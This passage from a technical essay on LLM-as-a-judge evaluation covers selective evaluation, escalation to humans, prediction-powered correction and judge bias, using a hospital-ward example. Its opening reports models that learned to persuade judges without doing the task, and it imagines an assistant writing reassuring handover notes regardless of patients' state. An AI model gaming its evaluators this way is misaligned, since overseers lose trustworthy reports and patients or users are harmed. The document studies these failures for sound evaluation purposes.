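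Models trained with the reasoning judges scored very well when GPT-OSS-120B evaluated them. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to persuade judges without doing the task, even though the judges' instructions prohibited such tricks. The outputs also persuaded GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. On the ward, an assistant could similarly write handover notes that convince every judge its patients are doing well, whether or not they are.

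### Reasons to accept the judge's reading

The judge's reading can be better than the one it replaces. A nurse at the end of a shift may glance at the sedated man and say that he is fine, while a judge that has read his whole chart predicts what she would say after a careful look. In Hartmann's test of the pronoun "they", the best model agreed more closely with a linguist's careful labels than the majority of annotators did. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated how harmful 150 model responses were. The judge's rank correlation with the average of two authors' ratings was 0.831, compared with 0.822 for the third author.

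On a measure that also counts differences in level, the judge did slightly worse than a person, 0.786 against 0.807, because it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did. A judge can therefore be as good as another person on average and still have a consistent bias, which training can exploit. Suppose the judge matches the nurses' considered answer 90% of the time and a hurried nurse matches it 75% of the time. If the nurses' mistakes are scattered, the majority of five hurried nurses is also right about 90% of the time. The care assistant has little to gain from scattered mistakes, but if the judge's mistakes all involve sedated patients, the assistant can learn to produce more such cases. Nurses share habits too, and when those habits lead them to the same mistakes, their majority has the same weakness.

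Another reply is that people's readings aren't fixed either. Nurses may answer "Is he comfortable?" and "Is he doing well?" differently about the same patient. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped participants' answers, and that participants judged each behavior in isolation, without much time to deliberate or weigh principles against each other. So the wording of the question may explain why a judge and a person disagree. Because people's answers vary, *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing judges with the human ceiling whenever it is known.

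This is a good reason not to treat every human answer as the truth, but it doesn't support the judge's reading in particular. If the nurses' answers change with the wording, the hospital learns that the matter is unsettled, which it wouldn't learn from a judge that always answers "contentment". The system should then keep both candidates.

The most practical reply is that someone has to decide. The sedated man's next dose is due tonight, and the assistant must recommend giving or withholding it, even if the ethics committee won't meet in time. A judge's reading may be much better than an arbitrary default, but the assistant can use it tonight without settling what "doing well" means for every later patient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some courts decide cases narrowly to leave larger questions open. A learning system could do the same by using the judge's label for tonight's recommendation,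 recording the assumption behind it, and waiting for a nurse to confirm the label before using it to rule out a candidate reward.

### Tests that would reveal a substitution

The easiest test needs no new answers. The developer removes the judge's labels, fits the candidate rewards to the human answers alone, and checks whether they differ again on sedated patients. If they do, the judge's labels settled the question. This result identifies which decisions the hospital can take back to the nurses, though it doesn't show that the judge was wrong.

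To measure how much the judge's labels depend on what the nurses mean, researchers can vary the nurses' meaning, as in the experiment proposed for the maze. Half of the case notes would contain realistic clues that the nurses mean health, and the other half would contain clues that they mean contentment. Suppose the judge answers "contentment" on 95% of disputed cases when the nurses mean contentment, and on 90% when they mean health. A label for contentment should then multiply the odds that the nurses mean contentment by 95/90, or about 1.06, instead of by 9. Even if the labels were independent, three of them would move even odds only to about 1.2 to 1, and the system would keep asking.

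The developer can also change the judge and see whether a different candidate reward wins. OpenAI recommends testing how its ranker's results vary with the base model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a similar check during training, scoring the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treating a growing gap between the scores as a sign of reward hacking. A changed result is strong evidence that the first judge's reading mattered, but an unchanged result is much weaker evidence of safety. Judges from different companies share many biases, and the outputs that Liu and colleagues studied persuaded more than one judge.

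Rewording the rule works in much the same way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, who decide it and consider whether the text needs revision. Showing the judge some human answers can serve the same purpose. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), leading models disagreed substantially about whether AI agents had handled private information appropriately. Once they saw people's annotations for the same prompts, they agreed more with one another and with the authors' careful labels, so they had evidently been relying partly on their own assumptions before.

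If no better judge is available, the trained model's own probabilities can be used as a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores were still rising. But this only shows that the model has stopped learning the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that differs from what people want.

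The most direct test is to ask people afterwards. OpenAI writes that the ground truth about its proposed changes would require asking people about both the changes and their effects on the model's behavior, but it did not validate its final proposals with the participants. On the ward, the developer could train one assistant on each candidate reward, collect cases where the two act differently, and ask the nurses which action they prefer, without telling them which reward the judge favored. A few cases are enough to detect a serious substitution. If the nurses would reject the action from the judge's preferred reward in 30% of such cases, ten independent cases have a 97% chance of including at least one rejection.

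Some of the cases must come from the latest version of the assistant, because training may have moved it toward patients or treatments that the judge misreads. They should also be new to anyone who has adjusted the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave exactly the same label as humans on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) describes tuning a prompt with DeepSeek as the judge. On new cases, DeepSeek's agreement with people (weighted kappa) fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi K3's, with the same prompt, stayed at 0.71. A hospital that tests its judge only on the cases it used to tune the prompt could easily mistake a judge whose agreement drops on new cases for one whose agreement holds steady.

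## Letting the judge answer only when it is confident

Under *selective evaluation*, a judge answers a query only when its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains and passes the query to a stronger judge or a person, which is called *escalation*. The share of queries the judge answers itself is its *coverage*. Ideally, the judge on the ward would handle the easy patients and leave the sedated man to the nurses.

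In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave this idea a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerable chance of missing it, $\delta$. The method then looks for a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P\big(f(x) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

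Here $f(x)$ is the judge's answer to query $x$, $c(x)$ is its confidence, and $y_{\text{human}}$ is the answer most people gave. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, there is at least a 90% chance that the judge will agree with people on at least 80% of the queries it answers.

### Choosing the threshold

The method needs a *calibration set*, a sample of queries with known human answers. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. They start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. If there are $n$ such cases and $k$ disagreements, the observed rate is $k/n$, but the true rate could be higher. They therefore calculate an upper bound:

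$$\hat{R}^+(\lambda) = \sup\big\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\big\}$$

This bound is the highest true rate of disagreement that would still produce $k$ or fewer disagreements at least 10% of the time. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, they lower the threshold and repeat the test. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the nurses have answered 500 queries and the hospital wants 80% agreement:

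| Confidence at least | Cases | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 15.0% | pass |
| 0.85 | 250 | 40 | 16% | 19.4% | pass |
| 0.80 | 300 | 54 | 18% | 21.2% | fail |

The hospital sets the threshold at 0.85, and the judge answers half of the queries. At 0.80 the observed rate was also below 20%, but that could easily have been luck.

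### Measuring confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the judge gives to its own answer. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chat responses, this probability differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by 0.217 on average. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers was no better.

Jung and colleagues propose *simulated annotators* instead. They show the judge a few preferences recorded from one human annotator and have it predict that annotator's choice in the new case. They repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the probabilities:

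$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

Here $E_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$, and $N$ is the number of annotators. On the ward, the judge's confidence would be low if one nurse's past answers led it to predict that the sedated man is doing well, and another's led it to predict that he is doing badly.

With five annotators and five examples each, the average error in GPT-4 Turbo's confidence fell to 0.095. Its *AUROC*, the chance that it was more confident in a judgment that matched people's than in one that didn't, rose from 0.642 to 0.723 (guessing gives 0.5). However, most of this improvement remained when the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with random ones (error 0.113, AUROC 0.705). So on chat responses, varying the prompt seems to have helped more than imitating particular people. On summaries, random labels hardly improved the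 AUROC, while real ones raised it from 0.731 to 0.755.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found a measure that takes less compute and works better. They ask the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, and average the probabilities. The closer the average is to 50%, the less they trust the answer. As with soft labels, averaging makes a judge with a strong position bias look undecided, but that does no harm here because both kinds of judge should abstain. For one Qwen model on MT-Bench, this measure had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators. However, it requires the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't reveal.

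### Passing queries to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues arrange three judges from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each query goes to the cheapest judge first and moves to the next only if the current judge isn't confident enough. They calibrate each judge on the cases the earlier ones declined, and divide $\delta$ among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

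On chat comparisons, the three judges together answered 79.1% of queries and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. The two weaker models supplied 88.1% of the answers. GPT-4 alone, answering every query, agreed with people about 78% of the time. Declining a fifth of the queries therefore raised agreement by only a few points, and much of the benefit was that cheaper models could give most of the answers. With one simulated annotator per judge, a similar setup cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4. With five annotators per judge and an 85% agreement target, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every query.

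Higher targets reduced coverage considerably. With a target of 85% agreement on chat comparisons, the judges covered 63.2% of queries, and with a target of 90% on summaries, they covered 55.7%. The researchers repeated the summary experiment 1,000 times with different calibration sets, and the judges met the target in 90.8% of runs, as guaranteed.

### What newer judges achieve

These judges are now very old. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the method with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85% agreement, and at least 90% of runs should have met it:

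| Data | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chat comparisons (Chatbot Arena) | 51.8% | 90.2% |
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval) | 34.1% | 90.8% |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 31.0% | 46.9% |

The guarantee failed badly on the last dataset, the one closest to a dispute over values. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't reliably rise with agreement. They trained a small network on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to estimate confidence better. This raised coverage by 2 to 6 points, but the judges still met the target on HH-RLHF in only 51.6% of runs.

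Their explanation is probably incomplete. Because the method stops at the first threshold that fails, it can choose a bad threshold only if one passes by chance. That happens at most 10% of the time, however poorly confidence ranks the cases, so a poor ranking should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Small test sets can explain part of the shortfall, since even a good threshold sometimes misses the target by chance. But a success rate of 47% suggests that the calibration cases also differed from the test cases, or that the software departed from the method.

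Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B with a target of 90% agreement. Depending on the model, the judges answered 43 to 58% of queries on Chatbot Arena and 25 to 54% on MT-Bench. With a 95% target on MT-Bench, the weakest judge answered 1.8% of queries and Llama answered 7.2%. The researchers had removed every comparison that people called a tie, so the judges would probably answer a smaller share of unfiltered queries.

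Their guarantee is weaker than Jung and colleagues', because it limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. In exchange, it permits more coverage. A threshold passes if

$$\sum_{i} S_i\,(E_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the judge answers case $i$ and $E_i$ is 1 if it disagrees with people. On the ward, the threshold of 0.80 gives 54 × 0.8 − 246 × 0.2 = −6, so it passes. The judge would cover 60% of queries instead of 50%, but the hospital would run a higher risk that its own threshold is a bad one.

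Other methods add a step before the judge abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation and keeps the guarantee, but leaves subjective questions to future work. When there are more than two responses, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first finds a shortlist that very likely contains the one people prefer, then either picks from it or abstains.

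The best judges of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and can probably answer more of the queries that have a clear answer. Greater ability helps less where people disagree, because no judge can agree with individual people more often than the majority's answer does.

### One million queries

At 79.1% coverage, the judge leaves 209,000 of every million queries for people to answer. Selective evaluation therefore cuts the human work by a constant factor, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of queries. With a target of 80% agreement, up to 158,200 of the judge's 791,000 answers could also differ from people's.

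Coverage is also likely to be lower on the queries a learning system needs answered. Take the earlier judge that matches people on 92% of clear cases and 55% of borderline ones. In a random sample with 10% borderline cases, it could answer everything and still exceed 80% agreement. If four fifths of the queries are borderline, it could maintain 80% agreement by answering all the clear ones but only about one in eight of the others, for a coverage of about 30%. Even that figure assumes the judge's confidence separates clear cases from borderline ones perfectly, and judges are poor at recognizing contested cases.

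People could answer the rest by hand. At the prices given earlier, 209,000 answers would cost about $17,000 from crowd workers judging short comments, or between $836,000 and $6.7 million from lawyers comparing documents, who would need about 6,700 hours. The answers would often be worth having, because many of the declined cases aren't hopelessly divisive. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human answers for each of 600 chat comparisons. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority on cases the judges declined, compared with 90.2% on those the judges answered.

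Sampling requires far fewer answers. A thousand answers on randomly chosen declined cases would show how often people prefer one kind of outcome to within about 3 percentage points, whether there are 209,000 cases or ten million. But the hospital needs to know which reward the nurses meant, and an average doesn't show which outcome they prefer in each case. It would do better to group the declined cases and have nurses answer a few from each group. With 200 groups, five answers per group would total 1,000. A group could still mix patients whom the nurses would treat differently, so grouping the cases is itself a form of extrapolation.

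The hospital could also leave the ambiguity open. The developer would then have to keep several candidate rewards and train the care assistant to avoid actions on which they differ sharply, such as deep sedation when a lighter dose would do. The assistant would sometimes be too cautious, and it would need a nurse whenever the rewards differ sharply on every available action. Only dropping the unanswered queries from the training data would not keep the question open, because a reward model fitted to the other 791,000 answers would still give the sedated man a score, and the assistant would learn from it.

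### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns the majority's answer, so a judge can meet it without showing that people disagreed. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, people compared two summaries of an 18-year-old's post asking for advice on credit cards, and only 60% preferred the first. Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three judges, was confident enough to choose that summary, and this counted as a success. The standard was even weaker for chat comparisons, because the calibration data had only one person's answer per case.

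The guarantee also holds only on average over all the queries the judge answers. If one kind of case makes up a share $s$ of those queries, the judge's error rate on that kind can be as high as $\alpha/s$ without breaking the guarantee. With a target of 80% agreement, the judge could be wrong about every patient of a kind that accounts for a fifth of the queries it answers.

Finally, new queries have to come from the same population as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues relaxed this condition by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. The judges still met every target in more than 90% of runs, with somewhat lower coverage. This is reassuring for a company that wants to evaluate a new chatbot, but the users' requests and people's reasons for preferring one response to another still came from the same source. Extrapolating a reward is harder because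 the old answers don't cover the new kind of case.

Suppose the nurses' 500 calibration cases include no heavily sedated patients, and the judge agrees with the nurses on 92% of the cases it answers. When heavily sedated patients later begin to arrive, the judge reads that they are content, like the happy patients in the calibration set, and confidently concludes that they are doing well. The nurses agree with only 10% of these verdicts.

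| Sedated patients among the judge's answers | Agreement on sedated patients | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no cases | 92.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 83.8% |
| 15% | 10% | 79.7% |
| 30% | 10% | 67.4% |

The judge is wrong in nine in ten of its answers about sedated patients. If those make up a tenth of its answers, an audit of all its answers would still show 83.8% agreement, above the promised 80%. Overall agreement falls below 80% only when their share reaches about 15%, but training can increase that share.

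### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how well such thresholds work when the cases change. They used small Qwen3 models that choose from a list of options, and calibrated them on familiar tasks such as sorting news stories. They then gave the models new tasks, including sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial tweets into 20. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar tasks to 55% on the bank messages and 60% on the tweets.

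A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. On the same two tasks, even among the 5% of answers the smaller model was most confident in, 30 to 60% were wrong. The researchers also removed the correct option, so that every remaining answer was wrong, and their full system abstained in only about 40% of these cases. The equivalent on the ward is a judge asked to choose between contentment and smiling when the nurses meant neither.

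These models are far smaller than any judge a hospital would use, and a stronger judge would make fewer such mistakes. But Saeed and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen, and that is true for models of any size.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a version of this. Suppose two hospitals have identical sedated patients, identical charts and the same judge. In one, the nurses agree with 25% of the judge's verdicts on these patients, and in the other with 75%. Nobody can tell the hospitals apart without asking the nurses about these patients, so the judge's confidence has to be the same in both, and it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Collecting more charts or more answers about other kinds of patient won't help.

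A few new answers can help a lot. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summaries, and tried to correct the judges' stated confidence when the task changed. They compared corrections fitted to the old task with corrections fitted to 16 labeled cases from the new one. For the eight main judges, this is how often each correction made the stated probabilities less accurate than leaving them alone:

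| Correction | Fitted to the old task | Fitted to 16 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (one adjustable number) | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling (two adjustable numbers) | 34% | 12% |

The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not what people preferred, so the method may need more labels where people disagree. Corrections like these also raise or lower confidence without changing how the cases rank, so they can't separate the sedated patients the judge reads correctly from the ones it misreads. They can lower its confidence on all sedated patients enough to send every one to a nurse, which may be the right result.

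The hospital can also recalibrate for each new kind of patient, as long as someone notices that the kind is new. Under Jung and colleagues' test, 11 sedated patients with no disagreements are enough to support a threshold for 80% agreement, and 22 are enough for 90%. The human work then grows with the number of kinds of patient, not the number of queries.

Automatic monitoring can partly help with that. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of recent answers with the usual mix. This check detected 95 to 99% of the changes in how common each answer was, most of which other detectors missed. It would miss the first few sedated patients on the ward, because the judge gives them the same verdict as most other patients. Another approach was to calibrate one threshold on familiar tasks and another on deliberately different tasks, then use the stricter one. With a 10% error target, this rule exceeded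 the target in 2 or 3 of 27 tests, depending on the model. That was the fewest of any rule that still let the judge answer a useful share of cases. The researchers found the rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

### Choosing which queries go to people

Escalating a query to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the judge to be right. The judge's low confidence doesn't guarantee this, because the case can be hard for the person too.

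*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a task where letting the judge answer only when it was confident worked. An AI system with a search engine checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of several crowd workers instead.

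| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People alone | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| AI, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

People were worse than the AI overall but better where it was unsure. Sending 15% of the sentences to people gained 1.6 points, though that is probably a little optimistic because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences. The figures also imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes. About 125 of these, more than half, were on sentences where it was confident, so no person would have reviewed them.

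A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found no gain on average. It collected human answers to 3,957 questions on safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78%. Two AI models' mistakes were more alike than a model's and people's, which is a good reason to escalate to a person instead of another AI judge.

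Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, people or model, used alone. The models' stated confidence predicted whether they were right with an AUROC of only about 0.7, and people's agreement with one another predicted whether people were right even less well. The researchers had also deliberately chosen tasks that models find difficult. The fact-checking system, by contrast, was built for one task, and its confidence was unusually informative.

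A router can also learn from the content of questions which ones need a person. Shi and colleagues trained some routers on past questions for which they knew whether the human and the model had been right. They also had a language model route questions using written descriptions of where people tend to do better. The trained routers gave inconsistent gains. Compared with one of the confidence measures, the language model found more of the cases where people could correct the AI, but it also overrode more of the AI's right answers. Any router trained on past cases has the same difficulty as the judge with new kinds of patients.

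A system that keeps several candidate rewards can also check whether the candidates fitted to the nurses' own answers disagree about a patient. If they do, it can send that patient to a nurse even when the judge is confident. This would send the sedated man to a nurse, while relying on the judge's confidence alone would not. Sending every such patient would again mean asking the nurses too many questions. The hospital could instead require a nurse for the first few patients on whom a particular pair of candidates disagrees, and let the judge answer for later ones only if its answers for those first few matched the nurses'.

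The nurse's accuracy also depends on what she is shown. Shi and colleagues found that on questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each. Jain and colleagues likewise found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing them only the search results and relevant quotations worked better, and raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%. A nurse reviewing the sedated man should therefore see his chart and hear from his family before she sees the judge's conclusion.

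## Correcting and guiding the judge with a small number of human answers

Escalation by confidence sends nurses the cases the judge is unsure about, so they rarely see its confident mistakes. A hospital can instead use some of the nurses' time to answer a random sample of cases and measure how far off the judge's overall results are. Nurses can also write down what a good outcome requires and have the judge check each case against their list.

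### Correcting a rate

Suppose the judge reviews 100,000 patient-days and approves 70% of them. The judge and the nurses then both review another 500 days, drawn at random from the same ward. The judge approves 72% of these and the nurses approve 60%, so the judge's approval rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from the overall 70% gives a corrected rate of 58%.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*, and the general formula is

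$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict on a case (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and $s$ is the nurses' verdict. $N$ is the number of cases that only the judge reviewed, and $n$ is the number that both reviewed. If the $n$ cases are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

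*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more verdicts from a biased judge narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) therefore corrects for the judge's bias instead of trying to build a better judge.

The same calculation can be reordered as 60% + (70% − 72%) = 58%. The 60% comes from the nurses alone. The judge contributes only the 2-point reduction, because it rated the 500 sampled days slightly better than usual. This is why a judge saves less human work than one might expect.

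### How much human work a judge saves

The saving depends on how the verdicts match up case by case. Suppose the 500 days look like this:

| | Nurses approve | Nurses reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 290 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 130 |

The nurses' answers alone would give an approval rate of 60%, plus or minus 4.3 points. The correction reduces the margin to 3.4 points, or to 3.2 if the hospital weights the judge's verdicts optimally. Without a judge, the nurses would have needed about 910 answers to reach 3.2 points, nearly twice as many as they gave. But 10 million more verdicts from the judge would reduce the margin by less than a hundredth of a point.

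Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is about as good as it gets. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, a judge can multiply the value of the human answers by at most

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.45 and the limit is 1.83. The proof applies to every method that is right on average, when verdicts are yes-or-no and samples are random.

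Their main result is that if the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the model succeeds at its task, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human answers needed. Suppose the nurses would approve 95% of the care assistant's actions and the judge matches the nurses on 90%. Out of 1,000 actions, 50 are bad and the judge makes 100 mistakes, so its verdicts give little information about how many actions are bad.

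A judge that is much better than the model can save more human answers. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 10. A leading model of late 2026 could have this advantage when it checks a small, cheap assistant, and so could any judge on a task where checking is much easier than doing. But the theorem gives only an upper limit. In the ward example, the saving is less than half, even though the judge matches the nurses 84% of the time and the assistant succeeds only 60% of the time.

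Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the limit stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it also applies to newer models than these.

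A judge can have a high agreement rate with people and still not reduce the number of human answers needed. If the nurses approve 95% of cases and a judge approves 95% at random, they agree 90.5% of the time and the judge has no overall bias, but its verdicts carry no information. A judge with high agreement can also have a large bias. With 90% agreement, it could overrate one version of the assistant by 10 points and underrate another by 10, enough to reverse a true difference of almost 20 points.

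Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get somewhat more from scarce human labels by estimating a model's failure rate together with two of the judge's error rates, and keeping both error rates within ranges that the human labels make likely. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in tests that estimated how often one model misclassified online comments as toxic or harmless and how often another produced unsafe text. Making separate estimates for cases where the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when there were few labels. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels.

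However, a wrong range produces a bias that more data can't remove. For example, a range based on ordinary patients might exclude the judge's true error rate on sedated patients.

### Reusing the answers for a new version

The nurses' 500 answers describe the judge's mistakes on one version of the care assistant. Training soon produces another version, and it is tempting to reuse the answers. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from epidemiology, makes this easy:

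$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the judge's approval rate, $q_1$ is the share of good cases it approves, and $q_0$ is the share of bad cases it rejects. In the sample, $q_1$ is 290/300, or 0.967, and $q_0$ is 130/200, or 0.65. The formula corrects the judge's 70% approval rate to 57%, close to the earlier estimate.

Now suppose the new version sedates more patients, and the nurses would approve only 50% of its days. The judge rejects just 40% of the bad days, because so many involve sedated patients who report contentment, and its approval rate rises to 78%. With the old values of $q_0$ and $q_1$, the formula corrects this to 70%, which looks like a large improvement even though the assistant has become worse.

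Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same calibration data put Gemma 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered correction with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

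Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, *Youden's J*, for each model. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, a clear sign that the two models shouldn't share calibration data. But models can pass this check and still be compared wrongly. On math questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically tied. The check also requires human labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labeling.

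A developer who only wants to know whether the new version is better needs fewer human answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes running both versions on the same cases and asking people only about those where the results differ, because identical results can't affect the comparison. If the two versions of the care assistant act differently for a tenth of patients, the nurses answer only about a tenth as many questions.

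### The individual labels are still wrong

A corrected rate is useful for deciding whether to deploy an assistant, but training requires a label for each case. In the sample, 70 of the judge's 360 approvals were wrong, as were 10 of its 140 rejections. At those rates, its 100,000 verdicts include about 13,600 wrong approvals and 2,100 wrong rejections, and correcting the rate doesn't show which verdicts they are.

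The developer could use soft labels, counting every approval as 0.81 and every rejection as 0.07. The average label would be about right, but every approved patient would get 0.81, whether he was recovering or sedated. If most of the wrong approvals involve sedated patients, the assistant would still learn that sedation is as good as recovery.

Correcting individual labels requires knowing what misled the judge. A common approach is to add a bias term to the Bradley–Terry model:

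$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is an outcome's true quality, $x$ is a feature that may sway the judge, and $c$ is how much it does. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons can't separate true quality from the feature's effect on the judge. Adding $\delta x$ to every outcome's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every probability the same, whatever $\delta$ is. On the ward, a judge might favor patients who report contentment because it overrates them or because they really are doing better. The verdicts would be the same either way, so the judge's labels have the same ambiguity they were supposed to resolve in the reward.

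Software that outputs a "debiased" score relies on an assumption, usually that the feature the judge is biased toward is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues made sure this assumption held in one test by building answers from true and false statements and adding empty elaboration to some, regardless of accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that the judge found from 50% to 82%. On two other datasets, better answers also tended to have more of the feature, so the correction removed real quality differences from the scores and made the results worse. The strongest judges had so little of this bias that the correction made no difference.

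A few human answers can show whether such a correction helps. With at least ten trusted labels, no harmful correction passed the researchers' test in 6,000 trials, though they estimate the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

Another solution is to show the judge the same content in two forms, so that any change in its verdict must come from the form. This resembles the earlier check of changing only what a patient mumbles. In the researchers' experiment, however, the added text was deliberately uninformative, so any effect on the verdict was a bias. A patient's statement that he is content does carry information, and only the nurses can say how much weight it deserves.

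### Having people write the criteria

Written criteria, like the rubrics developers use in training, leave the judge less to interpret, and AI judges can apply them cheaply. RAND, a research organization, found that AI graders with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

OpenAI tried this approach on contested questions in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), using the prompts and the roughly 1,000 participants of the Model Spec Ranker study. After ranking four responses to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, up to 5,900 of the 15,000 could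 be ready-made, so participants probably wrote most of the criteria, but not all.

A response's score adds up the criteria it satisfies, weighted by people's ratings:

$$S = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_i v_i\, \bar{r}_i\, n_i^{1/4}$$

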